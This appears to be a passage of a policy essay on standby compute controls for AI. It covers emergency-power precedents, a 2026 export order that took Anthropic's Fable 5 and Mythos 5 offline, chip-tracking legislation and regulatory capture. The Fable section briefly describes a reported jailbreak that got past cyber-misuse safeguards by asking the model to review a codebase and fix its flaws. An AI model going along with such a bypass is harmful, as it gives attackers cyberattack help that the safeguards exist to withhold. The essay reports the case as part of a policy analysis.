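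A complete list of chips would also make an unwarranted halt easier to enforce, and therefore more harmful, even if it made one no more likely. Without a list, many companies might evade the order.

### Higgs's ratchet

The economic historian Robert Higgs gives a more general reason to distrust emergency powers. In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), he argues that the US government grew during the 20th century largely because of wars and depressions. In each crisis, the public demanded action and the government took new powers. It gave up some of them afterward but remained larger than it would have been without the crisis, a pattern known as the ratchet effect.

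Higgs measures government mainly by the decisions it can make for people, rather than by how much it spends. During a crisis, officials often prefer commands to taxes because the cost of a price ceiling or a draft is harder to see than a tax. Courts then approve the new arrangements, agencies and companies learn to profit from them, and voters come to see them as normal. The next crisis therefore starts with a more powerful government and greater tolerance for using that power.

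Emergency laws can also outlast the crisis they were written for. In 1917, Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act, which let the president control certain financial transactions during the First World War. In March 1933, long after the war, Franklin Roosevelt invoked it to close every bank in the country for several days during a banking panic. Congress approved his action three days later and expanded the power. It later tried to control inherited powers of this kind with the National Emergencies Act of 1976.

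A serious objection to Higgs is that governments also grow between crises. The economist Randall Holcombe found in *The Growth of the Federal Government in the 1920s* (1996) that federal programs unrelated to the war expanded substantially in a decade of peace and prosperity, though falling military spending hid this growth. Congress likewise created Medicare and Medicaid in 1965, during an economic boom. A government that is larger after a crisis might have grown anyway, so its size alone does not prove the ratchet thesis. Testing the thesis requires knowing how large government would have become without the crisis, which nobody can observe.

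The price controls fit the thesis only in part. The general program ended in 1974, but a separate 1973 law kept controls on oil for several years after the first crisis, until Reagan, who disliked them, removed them in January 1981. The authority behind them expired that September. The administration opposed replacing it because it thought that merely having the authority would send companies the wrong signal, according to *The Unfolding of the Reagan Energy Program* (Parker, Bamberger and Abbasi, 1981). Higgs could reply that the controls had still made people more willing to accept the next set, though this is difficult to measure.

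Higgs's argument can support either side of the dispute over standby controls. An opponent can point out that a compute law passed during an AI scare might outlast the scare and become available to a president with other aims, as the wartime law did in 1933. A supporter can reply that governments write their broadest and least careful powers during a crisis, so a limited law written in advance might leave fewer permanent powers behind than one that a frightened legislature passed in a week. That depends on whether the limited law would replace emergency legislation or give officials a law to expand.

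### What separated the powers that governments used

| Power or registry | Starting point | Result | Time from start to result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price and wage controls | August 1970 | Nixon controlled construction pay, then froze wages and prices | 7 months, then 12 months |
| Gasoline rationing | Coupons in 1974, legal plan in July 1980 | No president activated it | No use |
| Draft registration | Resumed in July 1980 | No draft | More than 46 years without use |
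| New York City long-gun registry | 1967 | Police used it to enforce a ban | 24 years |
| Canadian long-gun registry | 1995 law | Parliament abolished it | 17 years |

This table can't be used to estimate the probability that a standby power or registry will end in use. The cases were chosen because they are well known and relevant, and a different author could choose five that all ended in use or five that never did. Unused powers also tend to attract little attention, so histories of emergency powers probably include too many dramatic examples. Even a complete list would mix very different cases. Activating price controls took one presidential order, while the New York registry became a tool of prohibition only after the city passed another law.

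The cases can still show what makes a power easy to use, which depends partly on how much is needed to activate it. Nixon needed a television address, an executive order and a small agency that already existed. Rationing needed at least a year of preparation and three more months to start, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars, so a president could not have used it to distract voters from bad news.

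The number of people who had to agree also mattered. Nixon could order a freeze alone, and he reversed his position within weeks. A president who wanted to ration gasoline had to make a formal finding about a shortage, and either house of Congress could normally block the rationing. A draft would need a new law. Practical readiness mattered less than legal discretion. The government printed billions of ration coupons that it never used, but it imposed the freeze with hardly any preparation.

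Public demand helps explain why Nixon wanted to use his power to freeze prices. Voters were angry about inflation, and a freeze seemed to offer an immediate end to it with no visible sacrifice. A draft would have obviously burdened young men and their families, and rationing would have offered only a fairer share of something scarce. The freeze's popularity also gave Nixon a reason to continue controls.

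Organized opposition stopped or reversed some of the other measures. The House defeated Carter's first rationing plan, and Canadian gun owners helped elect a government that abolished the registry. Opponents of the freeze organized too late. Financial History reports that the leaders of the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American labor unions, had called for controls for months but came out against Nixon's version four days after he announced it. By then the freeze was in force, and union members supported it slightly more than other people did.

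The freeze had all four features that make use likely: it was cheap, one man could order it, the public wanted action, and its opponents were not ready. These five cases therefore can't show which feature matters most. Separating the features' effects would require a large set of standby powers, including obscure ones. To find out how often the power itself made the difference, a researcher would also have to compare similar emergencies with and without a standby power.

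Standby compute controls would differ in the same ways. A registry with no power to suspend training would be closest to draft registration. Consolidation would make a halt easier to carry out. A law that let the president suspend training whenever it seemed appropriate would be much closer to the 1970 act, and the June 2026 export-control order against Anthropic shows that officials will use a broad power they already have. There is also some public demand, since most adults in the AP-NORC poll thought AI was developing too quickly. It is unclear how strongly the industry would resist. Several large AI companies have endorsed a slower pace, but investors and customers might still oppose a sudden halt.

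Making a power harder to use can prevent misuse, but it may also make the power too slow for an emergency. Gasoline rationing had a measurable trigger and a veto for either house, which made misuse difficult, but without advance preparation it would have taken about 15 months to begin. A halt that slow would be useless if AI became dangerous within weeks. A president who could suspend training in one evening might act in time, but could also do it to change the headlines before an election, as Nixon did with price controls.

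## How controls get used for other purposes

Nixon's motives for the 1971 price freeze were partly political, but he did use the controls to limit prices. Officials can also use a control for a purpose other than the one lawmakers adopted it for.

Scholars who study databases call the gradual form of this function creep. Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, defines it as a change in what a data-processing system is supposed to do that is "imperceptibly transformative" and therefore open to dispute. Suppose a government sets up a chip registry to be able to enforce a halt. Customs officers ask to see it to help them find smuggled chips. The energy department then uses it to forecast electricity demand, and later officials consult it when deciding which new data centers to connect to the grid first. Each step looks like a small extension of the one before, but by the end a registry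 created for safety affects which AI companies grow.

Whether a new use is improper depends partly on how the legislature described the registry's original purpose. If the law mentions only a possible halt, using the registry against smugglers is clearly a new use. If it mentions national security, officials could argue that nearly all of these uses fit the original purpose.

The AI Now Institute argues that people should expect algorithmic systems to be repurposed and are wrong to treat this "function creep" as an exception, because the ability to add functions is a core feature of these systems. A list of chips is much simpler, but once officials had it, they could search it for any reason.

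Repurposing can also happen suddenly and publicly, and to legal powers as well as records. In the clearest AI case, it took about a day.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released a new model in two forms. Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted organizations for cyber defense. Two days later, Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, told officials that its researchers had found a jailbreak, or a way around the safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called the administration.

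An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on Friday, June 12, and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down but did not explain the threat. Anthropic did not comply. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that took effect immediately, and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable.

Lutnick required Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign national access to the models, anywhere in the world, including the company's own foreign employees. He did not formally order a shutdown, but Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. According to a US official in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Amodei called Lutnick that night after realizing that the letter would have this effect, and Lutnick answered that this was the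 goal.

Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported that the stated reason was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specifics. The company understood the problem to be a narrow jailbreak that essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It later found that every model it tested, including some much weaker ones, could produce the same attack demonstration. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported Anthropic in an open letter.

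The administration's supporters described the danger very differently. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work, and that the government acted only after Anthropic refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out both accounts and calls the facts murky.

Lutnick relied on two export-control powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The department's regulations also let it privately inform a company that an export needs a license if there is an unacceptable risk that foreign military intelligence will obtain the item. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce had sent such "is-informed" letters fairly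 regularly to stop American companies from selling chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. Commerce had never before used export controls to cut off access to an AI model.

Extending the power from chips to models was legally doubtful, because a model stays on the company's servers when customers use it. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that Commerce had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export. A bill to give the department power over remote access was still before Congress. Rozenshtein still thought the order had a plausible legal basis, because Commerce could argue that some of a model's answers, such as information that helps someone carry out a cyberattack, are controlled technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds little support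 in the existing rules for another possible argument, that rivals can train a copy of a model on its answers. An Anthropic customer sued on June 23, but Commerce withdrew the order a week later.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

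Lutnick eased the order on June 26, allowing a list of trusted American organizations and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5. On June 30, he lifted the controls on both models. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman (2026), in *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, report that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, tell the government about malicious activity, and work with it on protocols for these and future models. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the license requirement if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

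Anthropic had also trained a new filter, which it describes in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The filter blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also stops more harmless requests.

In its June 12 statement, Anthropic said that officials should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". After the controls ended, it added that the rules should apply equally to all frontier developers.

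### Stopping a model without new controls

People who fear standby controls can point to how quickly officials used the old power for a new purpose. The administration was also already fighting Anthropic. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in February, President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using the company's models because it would not accept the Pentagon's contract terms. Anthropic had wanted to keep its models out of autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the June order as more evidence that the Pentagon had been right to drop the company. That does not prove that hostility caused the order. Government testers rejected Anthropic's first fixes, which suggests that at least some officials took the security problem seriously. But the power was broad enough that officials could have used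 it for either reason.

Supporters can point out that the government stopped a deployment without a chip registry, data-center inspectors or a law about AI, so rejecting all of these would not have protected Anthropic. In the net-value formula, r should therefore count only how much a new control increases the chance of repurposing. A chip registry would add little to officials' power to take a model off the market, since they can already do so with a letter.

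Supporters might add that a careful statute could replace such letters. But Commerce might keep using the letters even with a statute in place, since officials have little reason to give up an old power they find this useful. Kessler told the committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they ignore the administration's voluntary process for testing new models.

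The withdrawal after 18 days is some evidence against Higgs's ratchet, though the government kept more influence than it had before. Anthropic had made promises about future models, and the government had explicitly threatened to act again. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request without receiving such an order. One person familiar with the matter told Axios that the result was a "de-facto licensing regime".

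A halt to training might also last longer than the June order did. Customers noticed immediately when Fable disappeared, and Rozenshtein thought the government wanted a quick settlement because a long ban could shake confidence in the American AI industry. Stopping a training run takes nothing away from customers at first, so officials would probably face less pressure to reverse it.

The order is weak evidence that existing powers could stop training, since Anthropic could still train new models on the same chips. Export law covers transfers, and a training run by American staff in an American data center need not involve one. Commerce could probably stop foreign researchers from handling a model's weights, which would slow a company that employs many foreign researchers. The June order may have had a small such effect, because Anthropic's foreign employees lost access to its best models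 for two weeks. Dean Ball, who signed the July letter, speculated at the time of the order that people worried about existential risk might welcome it for slowing AI down.

### The Chip Security Act

Controls adopted for other purposes can also be used for a pause. The sponsors of the Chip Security Act want to stop chip smuggling. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Act by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to the think tank American Compass. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the Act, cites reports that smugglers took more than $1 billion worth of controlled NVIDIA chips into China in three months, and that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its latest model on smuggled chips. A legislator who wants America to build AI as fast as possible could find these reports persuasive. But the Act would also provide information that a government would need for a pause.

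*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026) quotes the committee's text. Within a year, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips that companies export or transfer within foreign countries. The department could choose among several mechanisms. Auditors could periodically visit the customer's site and count the chips, or companies could attest to where their chips are. The strictest option would require each chip to signal its location when it comes online. Companies would also have to report any chips whose location the mechanism could not confirm and any evidence of tampering.

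The department would have another year to finish studying stronger mechanisms, then up to two more years to require them. They might therefore not be required until four years after the Act became law, which is late for anyone who expects AI to automate its own development within two years.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents NVIDIA and other chip companies, opposed the bill in March and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* reports that the association also argued that rushing to require costly and unproven features could damage foreign trust in American chips. GeoComply, which specializes in verifying location, joined other firms in a letter supporting the bill. This fits Volokh's point about political power, since companies that expect to sell a control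 have a reason to lobby for it.

Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and cosponsor of the Act, said in November that NVIDIA had privately contradicted the industry's position. He told MIT Technology Review that the company's representatives had said of the requirements, "yeah, of course we can do this", but never put it in writing. NVIDIA did not respond to requests for confirmation, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

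Foster wants the bill to pass, so his account needs other support, and NVIDIA's products provide some. In December 2025, the company announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips and could show which country they are in. According to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, NVIDIA said on November 30, 2026, that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use the software, which can track chips for government audits.

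The two sides may mean different things by "feasible". Inspections and attestations are clearly possible. NVIDIA can probably make a chip report its location, but a determined smuggler might still be able to fake the report. Barnett and colleagues' low rating in 2025 was for tracking built into the hardware, and Foster's account does not show that anyone has made such tracking secure.

The Act came close to becoming law at the end of 2026. In July, senators planned to add it to their version of the annual defense bill, according to Office of Senator Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026). Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century. Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signaled his support on December 3. Five days later, a senior House Republican released the text of the defense bill. Reuters' *US House set to consider defense bill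 with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reported that the text contained new requirements for businesses to track their chips and that the House could vote on the bill that week.

The Act would supply only part of what a halt requires. Suppose the company with 100,000 H100s kept 20,000 of them in another country. The Act could help officials find those 20,000 if the company exported or moved them after the rule took effect. It would not cover the 80,000 in the United States, and it would not give anyone the authority to suspend training. It would support a domestic halt mainly by making it harder for the company to continue training abroad in secret.

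Some people already want to track chips for more than preventing smuggling. The committee's text lets the Commerce Department keep a record of the location and user of every advanced chip that companies export. Rehman, who planned to join a PauseAI march, wants the record to be compulsory, partly because it could later help verify a treaty.

Foster's next proposal would go much further. He plans to introduce a bill in the new year that would require a license to operate advanced AI chips and a check before each chip could connect. PauseAI's pause button also depends on chips that need a license for heavy use. If Congress passed Foster's bill, a later government could try to enforce a halt by refusing or withdrawing licenses, whatever Foster's reasons for proposing them. How easily it could do so would depend on the grounds for refusal that Congress wrote into the law.

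The same records could also help a government speed up AI development. If it adopted a registry to prepare for a halt but then decided to race China, the registry would show which companies had enough chips for a crash program.

### Census records in wartime

A registry would also hold information that companies had provided on certain conditions. During the Second World War, Congress changed such conditions after people had already answered the census.

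In 1940, the law barred the Census Bureau from disclosing what individuals told it, and President Roosevelt assured the public that answering could not harm them. In March 1942, less than four months after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, Congress suspended that protection through the Second War Powers Act, which let the Commerce Secretary give census information to other government agencies for use in the war.

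The historian Margo Anderson and the statistician William Seltzer later worked out how the government had used the records. The bureau began compiling figures on Japanese Americans within days of the attack, and it gave the army counts for small areas that showed where they lived. The army used the counts to plan the removal of more than 110,000 people, most of them American citizens, from the West Coast. The government held them in camps. In 1943, the bureau also gave the Secret Service the names and addresses of 79 Japanese Americans in the Washington area. The suspension ended in 1947.

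Much of this did not depend on the suspension, because the old rules already let the bureau publish counts without names. Anonymous totals would protect chip owners even less, because a few companies own most advanced chips and a table showing 60,000 of them in one county would usually identify the owner.

The army would probably have removed Japanese Americans even without census data. It had other sources of information, and it posted public notices ordering people to report. As with New York's gun registry, the records made a decision easier to carry out, but there is little evidence that they caused it. The comparison with chips is also limited because the harms differ. If a government misuses a company's chip records, the company may lose money or trade secrets, but it can usually hire lawyers and lobby Congress, which people being sent to the camps could not do.

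### Plausible uses of a chip registry

Enforcing sanctions and export controls is the most likely other use. Barnett and Scher offered national security as a reason for sceptics to support monitoring, and Congress is already close to requiring chip tracking for this purpose. If a separate safety registry existed, investigators would almost certainly ask to search it.

Officials might also use a registry for industrial policy. The AI Overwatch Act, which lawmakers have attached to the same defense bill, would let companies sell some advanced chips abroad only if the sales did not harm American supply. A registry would help officials judge which American companies were short of chips, and they might then use it to decide which companies should get more.

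Governments might also trade access to chips for other things. In July 2025, House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2025) objected that the administration was using chip export controls to bargain in trade talks with China. In August 2026, the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published a letter asking why Commerce had given the United Arab Emirates license-free access to sensitive American technology. Entities linked to the UAE's top intelligence official had reportedly invested half a billion dollars in a Trump family cryptocurrency venture. The letter does not prove that the investment influenced the decision. A registry of foreign-owned chips would give officials more to bargain with only if they could also restrict how the owners used the chips.

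Officials would also need a second power to put pressure on a disfavored company. A registry would show them which site the company most depended on, and they could then send inspectors there or hold up a permit. If a law copied MIRI's rule that owners need approval to move chips, officials could slow one company by taking longer to answer its requests. This would attract less attention than the June order, so it might be harder to reverse.

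The risk of surveillance depends on what information the controls collect. A list of chip owners and their addresses contains nothing about the people who use AI. Logs of every job on a company's chips would reveal much more about its research, and officials could plausibly use them to watch its plans or pass on its secrets. The idea that officials would use compute controls to read private conversations with chatbots is only conjecture. That would require far more access than counting chips or sorting jobs, and officials could usually get the records more easily by demanding them from the company.

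Other fears are also conjecture for now. A government might use a registry to seize private chips for a national project, or threaten a company's access to compute to change its models' answers about politics. An enemy might steal the registry to choose targets in a war. Officials have not used chip controls in either of the first two ways, and an enemy could find the largest data centers without a registry.

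The plausible uses differ so much that assigning a single value to repurposing can be misleading. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance of a minor use that does society 1 unit of harm, and a 5 percent chance of serious political pressure that does 20. The expected harm is 1.9 units, compared with 1 in the earlier example, and the control's net value falls from 1.1 to 0.2. But if the minor use is catching smugglers, many people would count it as a benefit, and the control could be worth more to them than its designers claimed.

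## Whether the controls entrench large companies

Companies could also use compute controls for their own ends. A rule that costs small firms more than large ones may benefit the companies it was meant to restrain. Some critics think the leading AI companies are counting on this.

### The accusation

In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture is when companies bend regulation to their own advantage. Sacks held Anthropic mainly responsible for a wave of state AI laws that he thought was damaging startups.

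David Sacks repeated the charge in July 2026, after Kimi K3, a Chinese model, beat leading American models on some tests. He warned against "bureaucratic controls fueled by hysteria, fear, and companies seeking regulatory capture" (Axios, *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation*). In August, Sacks said that Anthropic's Dario Amodei considered frontier AI too powerful to distribute, while he himself considered it "too powerful to centralize" (Kahn (2026), *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'*).

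Sacks was mostly attacking safety laws and pre-release testing. A Washington Examiner opinion article extended the charge to chips, accusing Anthropic of trying to "pull the ladder up" by supporting export bans as well as new liability and disclosure rules.

Critics read the employees' July letter the same way. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) reported that Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst, thought it outrageous that the two leading American labs wanted the government to promote limits on the whole sector. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* noted that every safety letter from a big lab draws this accusation, and called it "a charge, not a proven motive".

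Four days before the employees' letter, a group of companies led by Nvidia and Microsoft published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), a letter defending open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run. The companies argue that putting advanced AI behind a few closed models weakens competition and creates "single points of failure", and they ask policymakers to give startups and researchers more access to compute. The letter does not mention chip registries or consolidation, but an opponent of consolidation could use the same argument, since moving chips into a few buildings also creates single points of failure.

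The two letters did not divide the industry neatly. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 companies behind the open-weights letter, including OpenAI, which also endorsed the employees' letter. Anthropic did not sign the open-weights letter, but Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft did, although they are four of the five largest owners of AI compute. Nvidia has an obvious commercial interest in open models, because the people who run them need chips. Anthropic may have a commercial interest in regulation. Neither interest shows whether the company's argument is wrong.

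### How a safety rule can protect incumbents

The theory behind the accusation comes largely from the economist George Stigler. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), he argued that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit, because a government can do things for them that they cannot do alone, such as keeping out competitors. He pointed out that the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed any new major airline to start since the board was created in 1938. The existing airlines gained a lot, while each passenger lost too little to organize against the policy.

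*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI regulation is especially prone to capture because the technology changes quickly, companies know more about it than regulators do, and a few companies hold most of the resources. Officials who recognize their own ignorance turn to experts, many of whom work for the dominant companies. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that capture need not involve corruption, and that large technology firms have often exploited existing rules instead of seeking new ones, so a company can benefit from regulation it did not ask for.

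The controls could entrench large companies through fixed costs. Suppose every registered owner must pay $50,000 a year for an audit. At the 2025 price of roughly $31,000 per H100, a company with 100,000 chips has spent about $3.1 billion on them, so the audit costs less than 0.002 percent of that each year. A startup with 24 chips has spent about $750,000 and would pay almost 7 percent. If the registry required only a form that took $1,000 worth of staff time, the startup would pay about 0.13 percent, which is unlikely to drive anyone out of business.

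Kahn accepts that large companies comply more cheaply but doubts that this is enough to show the controls would entrench them. Restaurant chains probably find food-safety rules easier to follow than family restaurants do, yet San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants. The comparison is reassuring about paperwork, but it would be less so if the city required every restaurant to cook in one of a few approved kitchens, some owned by the chains.

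Companies can also influence a rule while officials are writing it. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-funded standards body with federal oversight, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war*. Compute allocation disclosures would be particularly open to this influence because someone has to decide which jobs count as capabilities research, and the companies understand those jobs best. A company could recommend a definition that covers its rival's preferred technique but not its own.

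But advice from the industry is not always self-serving. Five of the nineteen people who wrote *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* worked at OpenAI. The paper lists the concentration of power among the risks of controlling compute, and its first recommended safeguard is to exclude small-scale computing.

Anthropic gives a similar answer to Sacks. California's SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety protocols and exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million from that duty. In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, Amodei (2025) says Anthropic proposed an early version of the exemption to protect startups. In August 2026, Amodei argued that Anthropic's preferred form of pacing would slow only the very best models, which would hurt the leading companies and help their challengers, including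 makers of open-weight models.

This answer works well for limits on training, but less well for the hardware controls that support them. A small firm could be free to train whatever it liked and still have to account for its hardware, because a larger company might otherwise hide chips under the small firm's name.

The industry has also fought rules it was supposedly seeking. According to the AI Now Institute, large parts of it opposed SB 1047, an earlier California bill that would have applied only to the biggest AI companies and a narrow class of advanced models. Chipmakers opposed the tracking requirements in the Chip Security Act. This opposition is good evidence against the idea that technology companies are acting together to obtain regulation. It does not rule out the narrower charge that a few AI developers gain from a rule that chipmakers and other developers dislike.

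### Registering chips and moving them

A registry mostly leaves chips and their owners where they are. Consolidation is more disruptive, and under the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, it could affect even small clusters. The treaty's limit of 16 H100s would exempt nearly all private individuals, but the paper lists three standard eight-chip servers in one building as an example of a cluster the rule would cover. A single rack of newer NVIDIA hardware would also exceed the limit.

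The startup with 24 chips in its office would therefore have to find space in a declared data center. It would still own the chips, but it would pay rent, lose immediate access to its machines and need permission to move them again. If thousands of small owners had to relocate within 120 days, the operators of declared sites could also raise their prices. Some startups would probably sell their chips and rent computing power instead, so consolidation can change who owns chips even if the law doesn't regulate ownership.

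Google and Amazon rent out computing power and develop their own AI models, so a startup might have to keep its hardware in a rival's building. A law could reduce this problem by requiring data center operators to charge every tenant the same price, or by providing public facilities. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that American and European programs have shown that governments can supply compute on a large scale. It also argues that the features that make compute easy to control, such as how easily an owner can withhold it, make control by a few organizations the normal outcome. A public facility would have to counteract that tendency.

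Governments could protect more small owners by raising the threshold, but the controls would be less useful. If they exempted clusters of up to 1,000 H100s, which cost about $31 million, most startups and universities could keep their machines. But someone with a cluster that size could complete a run of 10^24 operations, the treaty's upper limit, in twelve days without anyone knowing.

Better algorithms make this choice harder each year. If the computation needed for a given capability keeps falling by a factor of three annually, a limit of 16 chips would have to drop to about five after one year and below two after another to provide the same assurance. MIRI's treaty would restrict AI research partly to prevent this. Standby controls don't restrict research, so a government would have to either keep lowering the threshold, which might soon end the exemption for startups, or accept that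 small clusters were becoming more dangerous.

### Who holds the compute now

Supporters can fairly reply that compute was concentrated before any controls existed. Epoch AI, a research organization, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google leads, with around 25 percent of all compute sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute*. The estimates are based on company disclosures and analysts' reports and exclude chips smuggled into China.

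The largest owners and the best-known AI developers are often different companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five developers were using in December 2025, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* describes where it came from:

| Developer | Compute in use (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Who mainly owns the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
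| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | The company itself |

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, so consolidation would help the companies they rent from more directly than it would help them. Anthropic, the company Sacks accuses most often, would still have to rent from two firms that also compete with it. It might gain, however, if the rule hindered smaller developers. Anthropic was planning to buy many chips in 2026, which could bring its interests closer to those of a hardware owner.

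Consolidation would probably not change the five largest owners' share by much. The other 29 percent includes big cloud companies, SpaceX and Chinese firms, so small owners hold only part of it. The greater change would be that fewer organizations could run a serious cluster without depending on someone else's building. A university, for example, might no longer be able to keep its own machines, a loss that would matter to it but barely show up in market shares.

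Amodei argues that AI tends to concentrate power whether or not governments regulate it, because the most powerful models need so much compute. MIRI thinks that without a halt, perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling superintelligence, which it considers much more dangerous than giving governments power over chips. Someone who accepts either argument may think it reasonable to accept a little more concentration among data-center owners in exchange for a working way to slow or stop AI development. But further concentration can still do harm, and it may do more harm in a market that already has few independent owners.

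### A measured precedent

We have better evidence about how another law, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), affected competition. The GDPR, which took effect on May 25, 2018, limits how organizations collect and share personal data. *Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022) studied the outside vendors that websites use to sell advertising, measure audiences and host content.

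The researchers selected more than 27,000 websites from the most popular in each EU country, the United States, Canada and the world. Throughout 2018, they repeatedly visited each site through a connection that appeared to come from France, using software that recorded which vendors the browser contacted. They began with more than 375,000 links between websites and vendors.

One week after the law took effect, websites were using 15 percent fewer vendors. They were more likely to keep the big ones, so the vendor market became 17 percent more concentrated. Google and Facebook gained the most relative to their competitors. In advertising, the category that regulators watched most closely, vendor use fell by 24 percent and concentration rose by 25 percent.

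By the end of 2018, total vendor use and overall concentration had returned to their earlier levels, though advertising was still 6.3 percent more concentrated. The later figures are harder to interpret because vendor use had been growing for years and there was no clean comparison group. Johnson and colleagues measured which vendors websites used but not what those vendors charged, so they could not tell whether the remaining vendors took advantage of their position.

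European regulators did not fine anyone in this industry until the end of 2020, but websites dropped smaller vendors within days of the deadline, apparently because enforcement was possible. Customers might likewise move to the largest cloud companies as soon as a law authorizing standby controls on compute passed, because they expected those companies to handle a future suspension order better. If years then passed without an order, some customers might move back, as the websites did.

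The comparison with the GDPR is closest for controls that create legal risk. The GDPR restricted what companies could do with data and exposed them to fines of up to 4 percent of their global revenue. A simple registry would restrict nothing, and registering would give a small cloud company's customers little reason to leave. They would have more reason to worry if officials could power off any site whose monitoring failed.

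The GDPR benefited companies besides Google and Facebook. Websites' use of privacy-compliance vendors more than doubled, and firms that audit or track chips could see similar growth in demand under compute controls.

The illustrative formula sets the harm from entrenchment at 0.5. If m is 0.05 and the other values stay the same, the control stops being worth having when that harm reaches 1.6, about three times as much. A registry limited to large sites would probably keep the harm well below that level, but consolidation with a threshold of 16 chips might not.

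### Large owners as targets and as opponents

Concentrated ownership makes a halt easier to carry out. A government that wanted to stop most AI training could begin with five owners instead of thousands, and each has known offices and executives and would lose a great deal by disobeying. The parent companies are all American, although some of their chips are abroad. If consolidation also made the small clusters easier to find, an order could reach almost every owner within days.

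But large owners are also better at preventing an order. Suppose a halt would cost the industry $100 billion. If a thousand companies shared the loss equally, each would lose $100 million and might leave the lobbying to the others. If five companies shared it, each would lose $20 billion and could justify spending heavily to prevent the order. AI leaders already have access to politicians. Fortune (2026) reported that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave $26 million to MAGA Inc., a political committee that supports President Trump.

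Some companies might support some halts. Dean Ball wrote in June 2026, in a passage quoted by Willison (2026), that developers recover much of the cost of a frontier model in the few months after its release, before rivals catch up and profits shrink. Delaying the release of a finished model shortens that period, but banning the training of new models could extend it, because nobody could build a better one. The company with the best model might quietly welcome such a ban, much as the established airlines welcomed a board that kept out new ones. A company about to overtake it would oppose the ban.

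The leading developer would gain from a halt only if the halt also bound its foreign competitors. Otherwise, Chinese developers would catch up. Cloud companies have invested heavily on the assumption that demand will keep growing. In 2025, about half of OpenAI's compute went to research and training, according to Epoch AI. If training stopped, the companies that rent OpenAI this compute would need other customers for that half, so they are likely to be among the most determined opponents of a long halt.

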